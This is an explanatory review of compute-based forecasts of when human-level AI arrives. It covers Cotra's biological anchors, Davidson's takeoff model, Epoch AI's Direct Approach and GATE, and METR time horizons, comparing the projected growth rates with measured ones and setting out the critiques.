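In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take about 10¹³ calculations per second. He scaled this figure up from the computing a program would need to match the retina, and he expected supercomputers to reach it by 2010. The inventor Ray Kurzweil put the figure at 10¹⁶ in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and predicted human-level AI by 2029. Supercomputers passed 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in 2011, but both estimates covered only the compute needed to run a brain-like program, not to train it.

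### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the compute needed to train human-level AI. She warned when she released it that the numbers were "very much in flux". The draft is more than 200 pages long, and Epoch AI published a summary in 2022 with her feedback.

Cotra asked when a single project could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one that, run in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She began by estimating how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods. She used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much compute had gone into "training" it. The question has several reasonable answers, which she called anchors.

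| Anchor | What it is based on | Median, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model, 1 second to 17 minutes of experience per correction | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized model, 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
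| Neural network, long horizon | The same brain-sized model, 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

The lifetime anchor starts from the compute a human brain uses while growing up. Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and 32 years is about 10⁹ seconds, so the total is about 10²⁴ FLOP, only about three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The brain's speed is uncertain. Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague who surveyed the evidence in 2020, considered anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible, which gives a range of 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP for a lifetime.

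Cotra thought 10²⁴ FLOP was much too low. If that were enough, AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft II, would have had a good chance of being transformative. She also compared human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys, and judged the algorithms of 2020 to be about 2.5 orders of magnitude (a factor of 300) less efficient than the brain. This raised the estimate to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and further upward adjustments brought her median to about 10²⁸, or 10,000 times the estimate from biology.

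For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors and their relatives were alive at any given time, and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode, a tiny worm. A total of 10⁴¹ FLOP over a billion years (3 × 10¹⁶ seconds) is about 3,000 FLOP/s per animal.

### The neural-network and genome anchors

The three neural-network anchors together have 65% of the weight. They assume that a transformative model would do about as much arithmetic in each "subjective second" as the brain does in one second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person takes in during one second, which is three or four words for a language model. The number of parameters follows from the usual ratio of parameters to arithmetic in neural networks, and the amount of training data follows from the number of parameters.

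To estimate the training data needed, Cotra used Kaplan's scaling laws, in which the number of examples grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8. A model with 200 times as many parameters as GPT-3 would need about 69 times as many examples (200^0.8), or 21 trillion. The median in her report was about 22 trillion.

The remaining input is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. For a model that predicts the next word, this is within about one subjective second. For a model learning a skill with slow results, it may be days or years. The short-horizon range is centred on about 32 subjective seconds. At that length, 22 trillion examples amount to 7 × 10¹⁴ subjective seconds, or 22 million years of experience. A total of 10³² FLOP then allows about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per subjective second, 140 times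 Cotra's estimate for the brain, which leaves room for the backward pass and for inefficient algorithms.

The genome anchor assumes the same amount of computation per subjective second but far fewer parameters. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, so the model would have half as many parameters as GPT-2. The total is still 10³³ FLOP because training would resemble evolution, in which each correction takes years to arrive.

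### From a compute requirement to a date

Cotra then projected three trends to the end of the century:

- The price of compute halves every 2.5 years, until it has fallen a millionfold.
- Better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.
- Spending on the largest training run rises quickly to $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She based the limit on past projects such as the Manhattan Project.

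Together these rates raise effective compute about 2.5-fold a year. Her model gave an 8% chance that a transformative model would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median year was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision. She thought the model overstated the chance by early dates, because it left out obstacles such as regulation, and understated the chance by later dates, because researchers would have time to find other routes.

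Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median earlier, to 2040, and put the probability at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had previously pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, including scientific research. The main reason for the change was that she now thought automating most of AI research would be enough. If people would need ten years to develop an AI scientist, AI systems that made AI research ten times as fast would cut that to one year.

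The lower target also made the short horizons more likely, since a model can learn to write and test code from quick corrections. She added an anchor for a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one second. Deep learning had also kept improving with scale, and some test scores had risen faster than forecasters expected.

### Davidson: AI that speeds up AI research

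In Cotra's 2020 model, research moves at the same pace whatever AI can do. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, changed this in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About AI Takeoff Speeds* (2023). His model is a simulation of the economy that repeats these steps:

1. The effective compute of the largest training run determines what share of cognitive tasks AI can do, weighted by their economic value.
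2. AI that does those tasks adds to the work of human researchers on software and chips.
3. The extra research makes each dollar buy more effective compute.
4. Once investors see how much AI could earn, they raise spending sharply.
5. Developers train a larger model, which can do more tasks.

Davidson took his estimate of the compute needed for full automation, about 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 methods, mostly from Cotra. His best guess was that AI that can do all tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can do 20% of them. At 2.5-fold annual growth, that increase would take ten years. With the feedback, it takes about three, and AI becomes significantly superhuman within another year, according to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023). The median date for human-level AI moved from 2053 to 2043.

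The feedback has most of its effect late, because until AI can do a large share of research tasks, human researchers and ordinary investment supply nearly all the growth. The date therefore still depends mainly on the compute requirement and the starting growth rate. Davidson's main result is about how quickly the last stages would follow one another.

### The Direct Approach: scaling laws in place of the brain

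In *The Direct Approach* (2023), Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI estimated the compute without using biology. They argued that if a model's text can't be told apart from an expert's over the length of, say, a scientific paper, the model can do the expert's job of writing such papers. Scaling laws predict how much compute it takes to train such a model, because the part of the loss that training can still remove also measures how easily the model's text can be told apart from human text.

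The removable loss is the average evidence per token that an ideal judge gains, when reading text by a person, that a person and not the model wrote it. To reach odds of 100 to 1, the judge needs ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, of evidence. Chinchilla's removable loss was about 0.16 nats per token, so about 30 tokens would be enough.

The removable loss would have to fall to 0.00046, about 340 times lower, for a paper of 10,000 tokens to leave the judge at the same odds. By the corrected version of Hoffmann's formula, that takes more than 10¹⁴ times Chinchilla's compute, or about 10³⁸ FLOP. Barnett and Besiroglu use a slowdown factor to account for people being much worse than an ideal judge. If a human reader needs ten times as many tokens to reach the same confidence, the requirement falls to about 2 × 10³² FLOP.

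A tenfold change in the reader's skill therefore changes the answer about 400,000-fold, so the result is no more precise than Cotra's. Barnett and Besiroglu treat the result as an upper bound, since a model could be good enough for a job long before its writing became indistinguishable from a person's. The method also extrapolates a formula fitted to models of up to 16 billion parameters over many more orders of magnitude. Its advantage is that researchers can test the formula on each larger model, whereas they can't rerun evolution to check the figure for nematodes.

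### GATE: spending as a result

Cotra chose a growth rate for spending, and Davidson set the rates before and after investors take notice. GATE (2025), a model by Ege Erdil, Andrei Potlogea and colleagues at Epoch AI, instead calculates spending. It combines a compute-based model of AI development with models of which tasks AI automates and of economic growth. Simulated investors weigh spending on chips and research against its future returns, and pay extra if they try to build too fast. Automation raises output, which funds more compute.

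GATE's addition lets a user see whether a projected cluster would be worth its cost, which Cotra's limit of 1% of GDP only approximates. But the user still has to enter how much effective compute full automation needs, and that number is uncertain. GATE also adds other uncertainties, such as how well the tasks still done by people can keep up with the automated ones. It is intended for exploring scenarios.

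### Whether the brain is a useful guide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected Cotra's method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that the compute a task needs depends on the algorithm, and that engineers will not use the brain's algorithm. He noted that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast AI by asking when computers will have 20 watts available. He cited Moravec's forecast of 2010 as an earlier failure of the same kind. He also expected that, well before 2050, a new approach would arrive that was too different to count as a steady gain in efficiency.

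Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that he saw the report as a tool for informing views on timelines, not as an attempt to settle them. That description is fair, but it doesn't explain why a brain-sized amount of compute should be enough for human-level AI.

The evolution anchor gives a rough upper limit of 10⁴¹ FLOP, on the assumption that a search with as much compute as evolution used should be able to produce intelligence again. *Biological Anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* (2022) argued that this limit holds only if researchers can define a set of possible designs that contains a workable one and that a computer can search efficiently, which nobody knows how to do. Lin also gave reasons why the designs of 2022 might never scale to human-level AI.

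Another weak point is the factor of 2.5 orders of magnitude between the brain and the algorithms of 2020. In a comment quoted in *Open Thread 422* (2026), David Schneider-Joseph noted that comparisons with kidneys and leaves would have given almost the same factor 20 years earlier or later. If so, it contains little information about the algorithms of 2020. An error in the factor could shift the lifetime anchor by several years, but that anchor has only 5% of the weight.

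Scott Alexander's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) sides partly with Cotra and partly with Yudkowsky. No new approach has replaced neural networks, and developers have improved them mostly by adding compute, as Cotra assumed. Yudkowsky's reasoning about the date has held up better than hers. He had argued that timelines would be shorter than Cotra's, either because deep learning would succeed sooner or because people would find something else, and the first explanation now looks likely. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) replies that estimating the required compute is the hard part of such a forecast, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Neither side can prove its case on that point until someone trains a transformative model and can compare the compute it needed with Cotra's estimate.

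### How much the wide ranges matter

Cotra's median compute estimates span 13 orders of magnitude, from the lifetime anchor to the evolution anchor. Effective compute would take 33 years to grow that much at 2.5-fold a year and 13 years at tenfold a year, so the choice of anchor matters less the faster effective compute grows. Cotra named the effective horizon length as the largest source of uncertainty.

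Alexander reports that keeping only the anchor for a human brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. He also argues that AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours, which would rule out a horizon of seconds. This argument confuses the length of a task a model can complete with Cotra's horizon, which is the time before the model gets a correction in training. Language models still get a correction for every token during most of their training. If they can nonetheless do work that takes hours, a long training horizon may be unnecessary, which would favour the anchors that require less compute.

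Hoffmann's result showed developers how to reach the same loss with less compute, but Cotra took it as a reason to expect a longer wait for human-level AI. She had fixed the size of the model in advance, and a brain-sized model would now need far more data than she had assumed. Readers of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* objected that a more efficient way to train models can hardly delay human-level AI. The delay makes sense only if the model has to be as large as a brain, and the new scaling laws suggest that a smaller one trained on more data might do as well.

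One of the report's early readers defended the framework by comparing it to a climate model. Anyone who thinks data is the real obstacle can raise the requirement or slow the trends and run the calculation again. This makes the framework useful for comparing assumptions, but two people with different guesses can get dates decades apart, and the framework provides no way to determine who is right.

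### How the projections compare with events

In Cotra's forecast, only the growth of compute can be checked, because her estimate of the compute needed for human-level AI remains untested. The table compares the rates she assumed after 2025 with measured ones. The cost and price trends come from Cottier and colleagues and from Epoch AI, and the rest are Epoch AI figures that Alexander reports.

| Growth per year | Cotra, after 2025 | Measured |
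|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | 1.4× | 2.4× |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3× | 1.5× |
| Training compute | 1.9× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3× | 3× |
| Effective compute | 2.5× | 10.7× |

Alexander rates the spending forecast more favorably. He compares the measured 10.7× with an expected 3.6× for Cotra and Davidson, probably because he includes the rapid growth that Cotra predicted before 2025, and he finds both close on spending and on price. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for the largest run in 2025 was not far off. If the cost of the largest run grew 2.4 to 3.5 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, it reached about $290 to $670 million in mid-2025. She expected growth to slow after 2025, but OpenAI's total spending on compute roughly tripled in 2026. Her model left out the lengthening of training runs, which explains part of the remaining gap.

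The largest error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra said she had spent the least time on. Her main source was a 2020 study in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI retrained six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 and measured the compute each needed to match AlexNet. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which means the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a longer halving time of two to three years, because researchers could aim directly at a simple test like that one, while nobody could yet measure progress towards a transformative model.

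Over ten years, training becomes 16 times as efficient if the compute needed halves every 2.5 years, and about 180 times as efficient if it halves every 16 months. A threefold gain each year makes it about 59,000 times as efficient. Cotra's estimate would have been far too low even if she had used her source's figure unchanged. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while methods for the most capable models could still improve a lot. A reader of the 2022 update asked Cotra about evidence that efficiency was doubling every year, but a faster rate was not among the main reasons she gave for her new dates.

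At least two critics had noticed the problem. A blogger known as Nostalgebraist argued that, for all its detail, the model depended mostly on the assumption that Moore's law would continue, and that its forecast of algorithmic progress was based on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that the model was overconfident because it treated quantities such as the rate of progress as single fixed numbers. Using a range for each would have given more weight to early dates. The model gave less than a 10% chance of human-level AI arriving as early as many forecasters now think most likely.

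The next table gives the date when effective compute would reach the median of each anchor at each growth rate. The calculation starts from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025 and adds five years of algorithmic progress to convert this into FLOP with 2020 methods. It leaves out Cotra's ceiling on spending, which would delay the last two dates in the second column to about 2054 and 2071.

| Anchor | At Cotra's rates | At the measured rates |
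|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2027 | already passed |
| Short horizon | 2037 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2040 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 2043 | 2030 |
| Long horizon | 2050 | 2033 |
| Evolution | 2060 | 2037 |

The lifetime anchor now looks too low. At the measured rates, Grok 4 had about ten times the effective compute of that anchor's median, but it did not transform the economy.

The later dates in the last column depend on compute that may not exist. Reaching the medium-horizon anchor in 2030 would take a run of about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, twice the size that Epoch AI judged feasible for that year. Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress improves the forecast, but the forecast is still sensitive to that rate, and this sensitivity caused the error. The rate is also still uncertain. A gain of 1.5× a year moves the medium-horizon date to 2034, and a gain of 10× a year moves it to 2027.

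Davidson's model has had a similar correction. Alexander cites a 2025 recalculation by John Crox that moved full automation of the economy from around 2040 to around 2030. Epoch AI's faster growth rates alone would have moved the date to late 2034, about half of that change. The rest came from cutting the compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Crox based that cut on his estimate that the AI systems of 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which he admitted was hard to support with data. His other scenarios, which varied this share along with the growth rates, put full automation between 2026 and 2036.

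In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report whose text was drafted by language models under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that the central estimates of compute-based models now fall in the 2030s. They recommend that independent groups test these models' assumptions and compare the predictions with events, as researchers do with climate models. The models share many inputs, including Epoch AI's growth rates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

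Some newer forecasts use the same method but don't base their compute estimate on the human brain. The AI Futures team's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimates the effective compute needed for an AI that can replace a company's programmers from the length of the coding tasks that current models can complete.

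## Forecasts that tie task length to compute growth

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. Many forecasters now start from it because it expresses capability in hours of human work and because horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019. Compute grew exponentially over the same years. If more compute causes longer horizons, a forecaster can estimate future horizons from developers' spending plans, without guessing how much compute a brain needs.

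### How METR measures a time horizon

METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning, whose results a computer can check. Skilled people do them first, so that METR knows how long each one takes. Each model then attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

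odds of success = (horizon ÷ human time)^slope

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.8. On one-hour tasks its odds are 1, or a 50% success rate. On ten-hour tasks they are 0.16, or about 14%. An 80% success rate requires odds of 4, which the model reaches only on tasks of about 11 minutes or less. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports horizons at both 50% and 80% success.

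A one-hour horizon describes a model's performance on METR's kind of task, which has clear instructions and a clear test of success. It doesn't mean that the model works for an hour, or that it could do half of the hour-long jobs in an office.

METR's first results gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's best model in early 2025, a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and showed that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. The estimated growth rate over the whole period was unchanged, but growth since 2024 was much faster.

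| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2026, METR | 196 days | 3.6× |
| 2024, Greenblatt | 185 days | 3.9× |
| January to August 2025, Greenblatt | 135 days | 6.5× |
| 2024 to early 2026, METR's new tasks | 89 days | 17× |

The middle two rows come from Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, gives a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year.

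The growth rate is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, including tasks that no person had finished. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

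Difficulty for AI does not rise steadily with each doubling of the time a task takes people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder than 2-minute ones. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The horizons of the best models of 2023 and 2024 were mostly in this range, so the growth in horizons in those years partly overstates how much the models improved.

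### Horizons too long to measure

METR's tasks are now too short to measure the newest models well. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimated 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of the tasks take people that long, and METR often had to guess the human time for those that do. If a model solves nearly every task, the results give little evidence of the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March she thought this was much too low.

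*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update from November 2026, added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that the models did much worse on tasks that need judgment. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 23% of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Treating these as three-hour and six-hour tasks and fitting METR's curve gives a 50% horizon of about 0.9 hours in March and 2.4 hours in October. These horizons are several times shorter than the best models' horizons on METR's tasks, but they doubled about every five months.

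Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI's and Google's data that horizons in real work are far shorter than METR's trend implies and are falling further behind it. Naam uses an 80% success rate, and the same fit supports his argument at that rate. The curve became flatter between March and October, so the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 18. These figures are rough because they extend the curve well below the shortest tasks in the data. The tasks may also have changed. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have given agents different work as the models improved.

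### Horizon as a function of compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what a slowdown in compute would do to METR's trend. Their model has two equations. The first is

horizon = *F*(*A* × *C*)

where *C* is training compute and *A* is the gain from algorithmic progress, so that *A* × *C* is effective compute. *F* can be any smooth function. The second describes how methods improve:

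yearly increase in *A* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *E* is the compute that a developer spends on experiments. A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that new ideas become harder to find more quickly as methods improve. The rest follows in four steps:

1. Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that the percentage growth of *A* is proportional to *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β.
2. If experimental compute grows steadily, *A* settles at the growth rate that keeps this ratio constant. Slower growth in *A* would raise the ratio and speed progress up, and faster growth would slow it down. On a logarithmic scale, *A* therefore grows λ/β times as fast as *E*.
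3. Whitfill and colleagues assume that training compute and experimental compute both grow in line with total R&D compute. Effective compute then grows (1 + λ/β) times as fast as R&D compute.
4. The horizon grows γ times as fast as effective compute, where γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more effective compute.

The result is

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

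If R&D compute growth slows from fourfold to twofold a year, its logarithmic growth rate halves, and a horizon that doubled every seven months will double every fourteen. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.454, and an earlier estimate for OpenAI puts λ/β at about 0.95. With those values, the horizon grows 0.89 times as fast as compute. OpenAI's horizon and compute grew at almost the same rate from 2018 to 2025.

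That agreement is weak evidence that one causes the other, because any two quantities that grow exponentially form a straight line when plotted against each other on logarithmic scales, even if they are unrelated. The claim that a slowdown in one would slow the other comes from the model's equations.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

The model requires γ to be constant. If it is, the horizons of AI models built with the same methods should fall on a straight line when plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales, with the same slope in every family. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which both come in several sizes. They inferred most of the horizons from scores on other tests. They also measured Llama directly on METR's tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does.

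The researchers had 30 data points, grouped by family and test. A fit with a single slope for all the groups had an R² of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The points levelled off at the top, perhaps because Meta trained the 8, 70 and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama on the same text, so the largest had too little data for its size. To correct for this, the researchers used Hoffmann's formula to calculate the least compute that would have reached each model's loss, which raised the R² to 0.949.

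Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive, since it covers only two families and some levelling off remained. The test also can't show whether better methods depend on compute for experiments, which is the more disputed half of the model, because each family holds the methods fixed.

### A slowdown after 2028

The researchers estimated OpenAI's R&D compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's figures. To project it forward, they used OpenAI's spending forecasts to 2030, which the news site The Information had reported, and assumed that FLOP per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. They projected that compute would grow at about its past rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

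| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% success | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One-month tasks at 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks at 50% success, if returns to compute diminish | 7 years |

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the growth they need comes after it begins. If the doubling time rises from 7 months to 14, a milestone four doublings away at that point arrives 28 months late, and one seven doublings away arrives 49 months late. A model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so it needs more doublings to reach a given task length.

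The last row uses a curve in which γ falls as compute grows. This curve fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better (R² of 0.972). If it is right, the first three delays are too short.

### Faster horizons without faster compute

Since 2024 the horizon has grown faster than this model predicts. OpenAI's R&D compute and time horizon have historically doubled at about the same rate, so a horizon that doubles every four months would need R&D compute to grow eightfold a year. OpenAI's spending on compute roughly tripled in 2026, and performance per dollar rises by about half each year, which together give about 4.5-fold growth. At that rate, the horizon's doubling time would fall only from 196 days to about 167. Part of the spending also goes on serving users rather than on R&D.

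Greenblatt noticed the opposite mismatch in August 2025. Developers had greatly increased reinforcement learning and finished several training runs much larger than GPT-4's, yet progress had no very large jumps. Time horizons therefore don't follow compute closely over a year or two, even if they do over six years.

The best evidence that something other than training compute is driving progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Its main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that training compute didn't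 cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI's help with research.

The size of the acceleration is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR is concerned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. iXBT reports growth of 16.4 points a year at OpenAI on a similar index since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14 points for the industry since late 2024.

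METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle the case against Whitfill and colleagues, because their model also counts compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute. He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

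If labour and compute both double, progress doubles, and compute accounts for 45% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli calculates that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration.

### Whether software progress can outrun compute

Whitfill and colleagues assume that experimental compute is the only thing that limits the search for better methods. More researchers, human or AI, would make no difference. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. They call the assumption contestable and cite a 2025 essay by Tom Davidson, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*

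Another version includes human staff, with labour supplying 67% of research effort and compute 33%. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Including human labour therefore changes the result little, but including AI labour could change it much more, because the quantity of AI labour rises with both compute and better methods.

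If AI does all the research labour, and each doubling of compute or efficiency doubles that labour, then with the same values, methods improve 2.6 times as fast as compute grows on a logarithmic scale, up from 0.95 times. The horizon then grows about 1.85 times as fast as before. Progress would still gradually slow if compute stopped growing. It would accelerate on a fixed stock of chips only if each doubling of efficiency were worth more than about 1.6 doublings of labour. That might happen if better methods made each AI researcher more skilled and also reduced the compute needed to run it.

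This calculation lets labour replace compute without limit, which is the weak point in the case for software feedback. A thousand good ideas are of little use if there are chips to test only ten. Economists often describe such cases with the formula

speed = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where both inputs start at 1 and a more negative ρ means that one is a worse substitute for the other. The table shows how much unlimited labour could speed up research with fixed compute.

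| ρ | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2× |
| −0.4 | 5.7× |
| −0.2 | 32× |
| 0 (the formula Tadepalli uses) | no limit |

A modest change in ρ can turn a small boost into an enormous one, and nobody has measured ρ well for AI research. Estimates from other industries may not apply, because AI researchers can get more out of the same chips by testing ideas on smaller models, stopping failing runs early and choosing experiments more carefully. But Epoch AI's evidence that some ideas work only at large scale suggests that small experiments can't replace big ones.

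Data from inside the companies suggest a moderate effect so far. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. By Greenblatt's formula, a twelvefold increase in labour alone would make progress 3.9 times as fast, about double what METR measured. METR considers the polls very weak evidence. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answers were 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff. By the same formula, losing that much compute would slow progress by 15% and losing that many staff would slow it by about 25%, implying that the agents speed up progress roughly 1.2 to 1.3 times. Respondents may have been thinking of their own team's deadlines rather than algorithmic progress.

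The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027, takes a position between the two extremes. It has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The group's forecasting model, like that of Whitfill and colleagues, makes the horizon depend on effective compute. But research progress in the model depends on labour as well as compute for experiments, and AI supplies more of the labour as it learns to code. Extra coding brings diminishing returns when compute is scarce, though better AI can also choose better experiments. A slowdown in compute growth therefore pushes back the group's forecast dates, but by less than in a model where compute is the only input.

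### Seven systems with both numbers

Testing any of these models requires training compute and time horizons for the same systems. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public record for 62 systems up to 12 August 2026 and found both numbers for only seven.

| | Closed systems | Open-weight systems |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in the audit | 27 | 35 |
| With a training compute estimate | 8 | 35 |
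| With a METR 50% horizon | 26 | 0 |
| With both | 7 | 0 |

METR has measured closed models, while most compute estimates are for models that anyone can download. Costa selected the sample himself, so the percentages don't describe all AI systems. However, none of the closed 2026 systems he included has a compute estimate, and those are the ones needed to tell whether horizons still follow compute.

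Even a smooth curve through seven points doesn't show what caused the rise. The newer models among the seven generally had better methods and training data as well as more compute, and many also reasoned for longer before answering. The missing models aren't a random sample either, because companies stopped disclosing compute as their models became more valuable. Whitfill and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using OpenAI's total compute. But they had to guess which chips the company used, what it paid and how fully it used them, and their result describes only one developer.

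Costa also found that METR's change of tasks affects the slope. For seven models measured on both versions, a doubling on the old scale corresponds to a 2.3-fold rise on the new one (95% interval about 2.0 to 2.6). The change alone could shorten a measured doubling time by about a sixth, so some of the faster growth since 2024 may come from the new tasks. METR also supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit. An error in its methods would affect most of the evidence, and no comparable set of measurements exists to reveal it.

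### How far apart the forecasts are

The forecasts in the table differ by several years on when AI would complete tasks of one working month (167 hours) with a 50% success rate. Whitfill and colleagues give their own dates, and the other dates follow from the starting points and growth rates in the left-hand column.

| Basis of the forecast | One-month tasks at 50% |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, doubling every 4 months | mid-2027 |
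| Capability scale of Ho and colleagues, at its past rate | second half of 2027 |
| Opus 4.6's 12 hours, doubling every 196 days | early 2028 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, old compute trend | 2029 |
| 2.4 hours on OpenAI's research tasks in October 2026, doubling every 196 days | early 2030 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, OpenAI's planned spending | 2033 |

Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating the capability scale from their *Rosetta Stone* study to METR's time horizons (R² of 0.85). They extended it to October 2028, when it gives a horizon of 17 weeks (95% interval 2.6 to 30). Their formula gives roughly 1,900 hours, close to a full working year, so they seem to count weeks of 168 hours. Their extrapolation does not include compute, and they warn that a slowdown in whatever drives the trend would break it.

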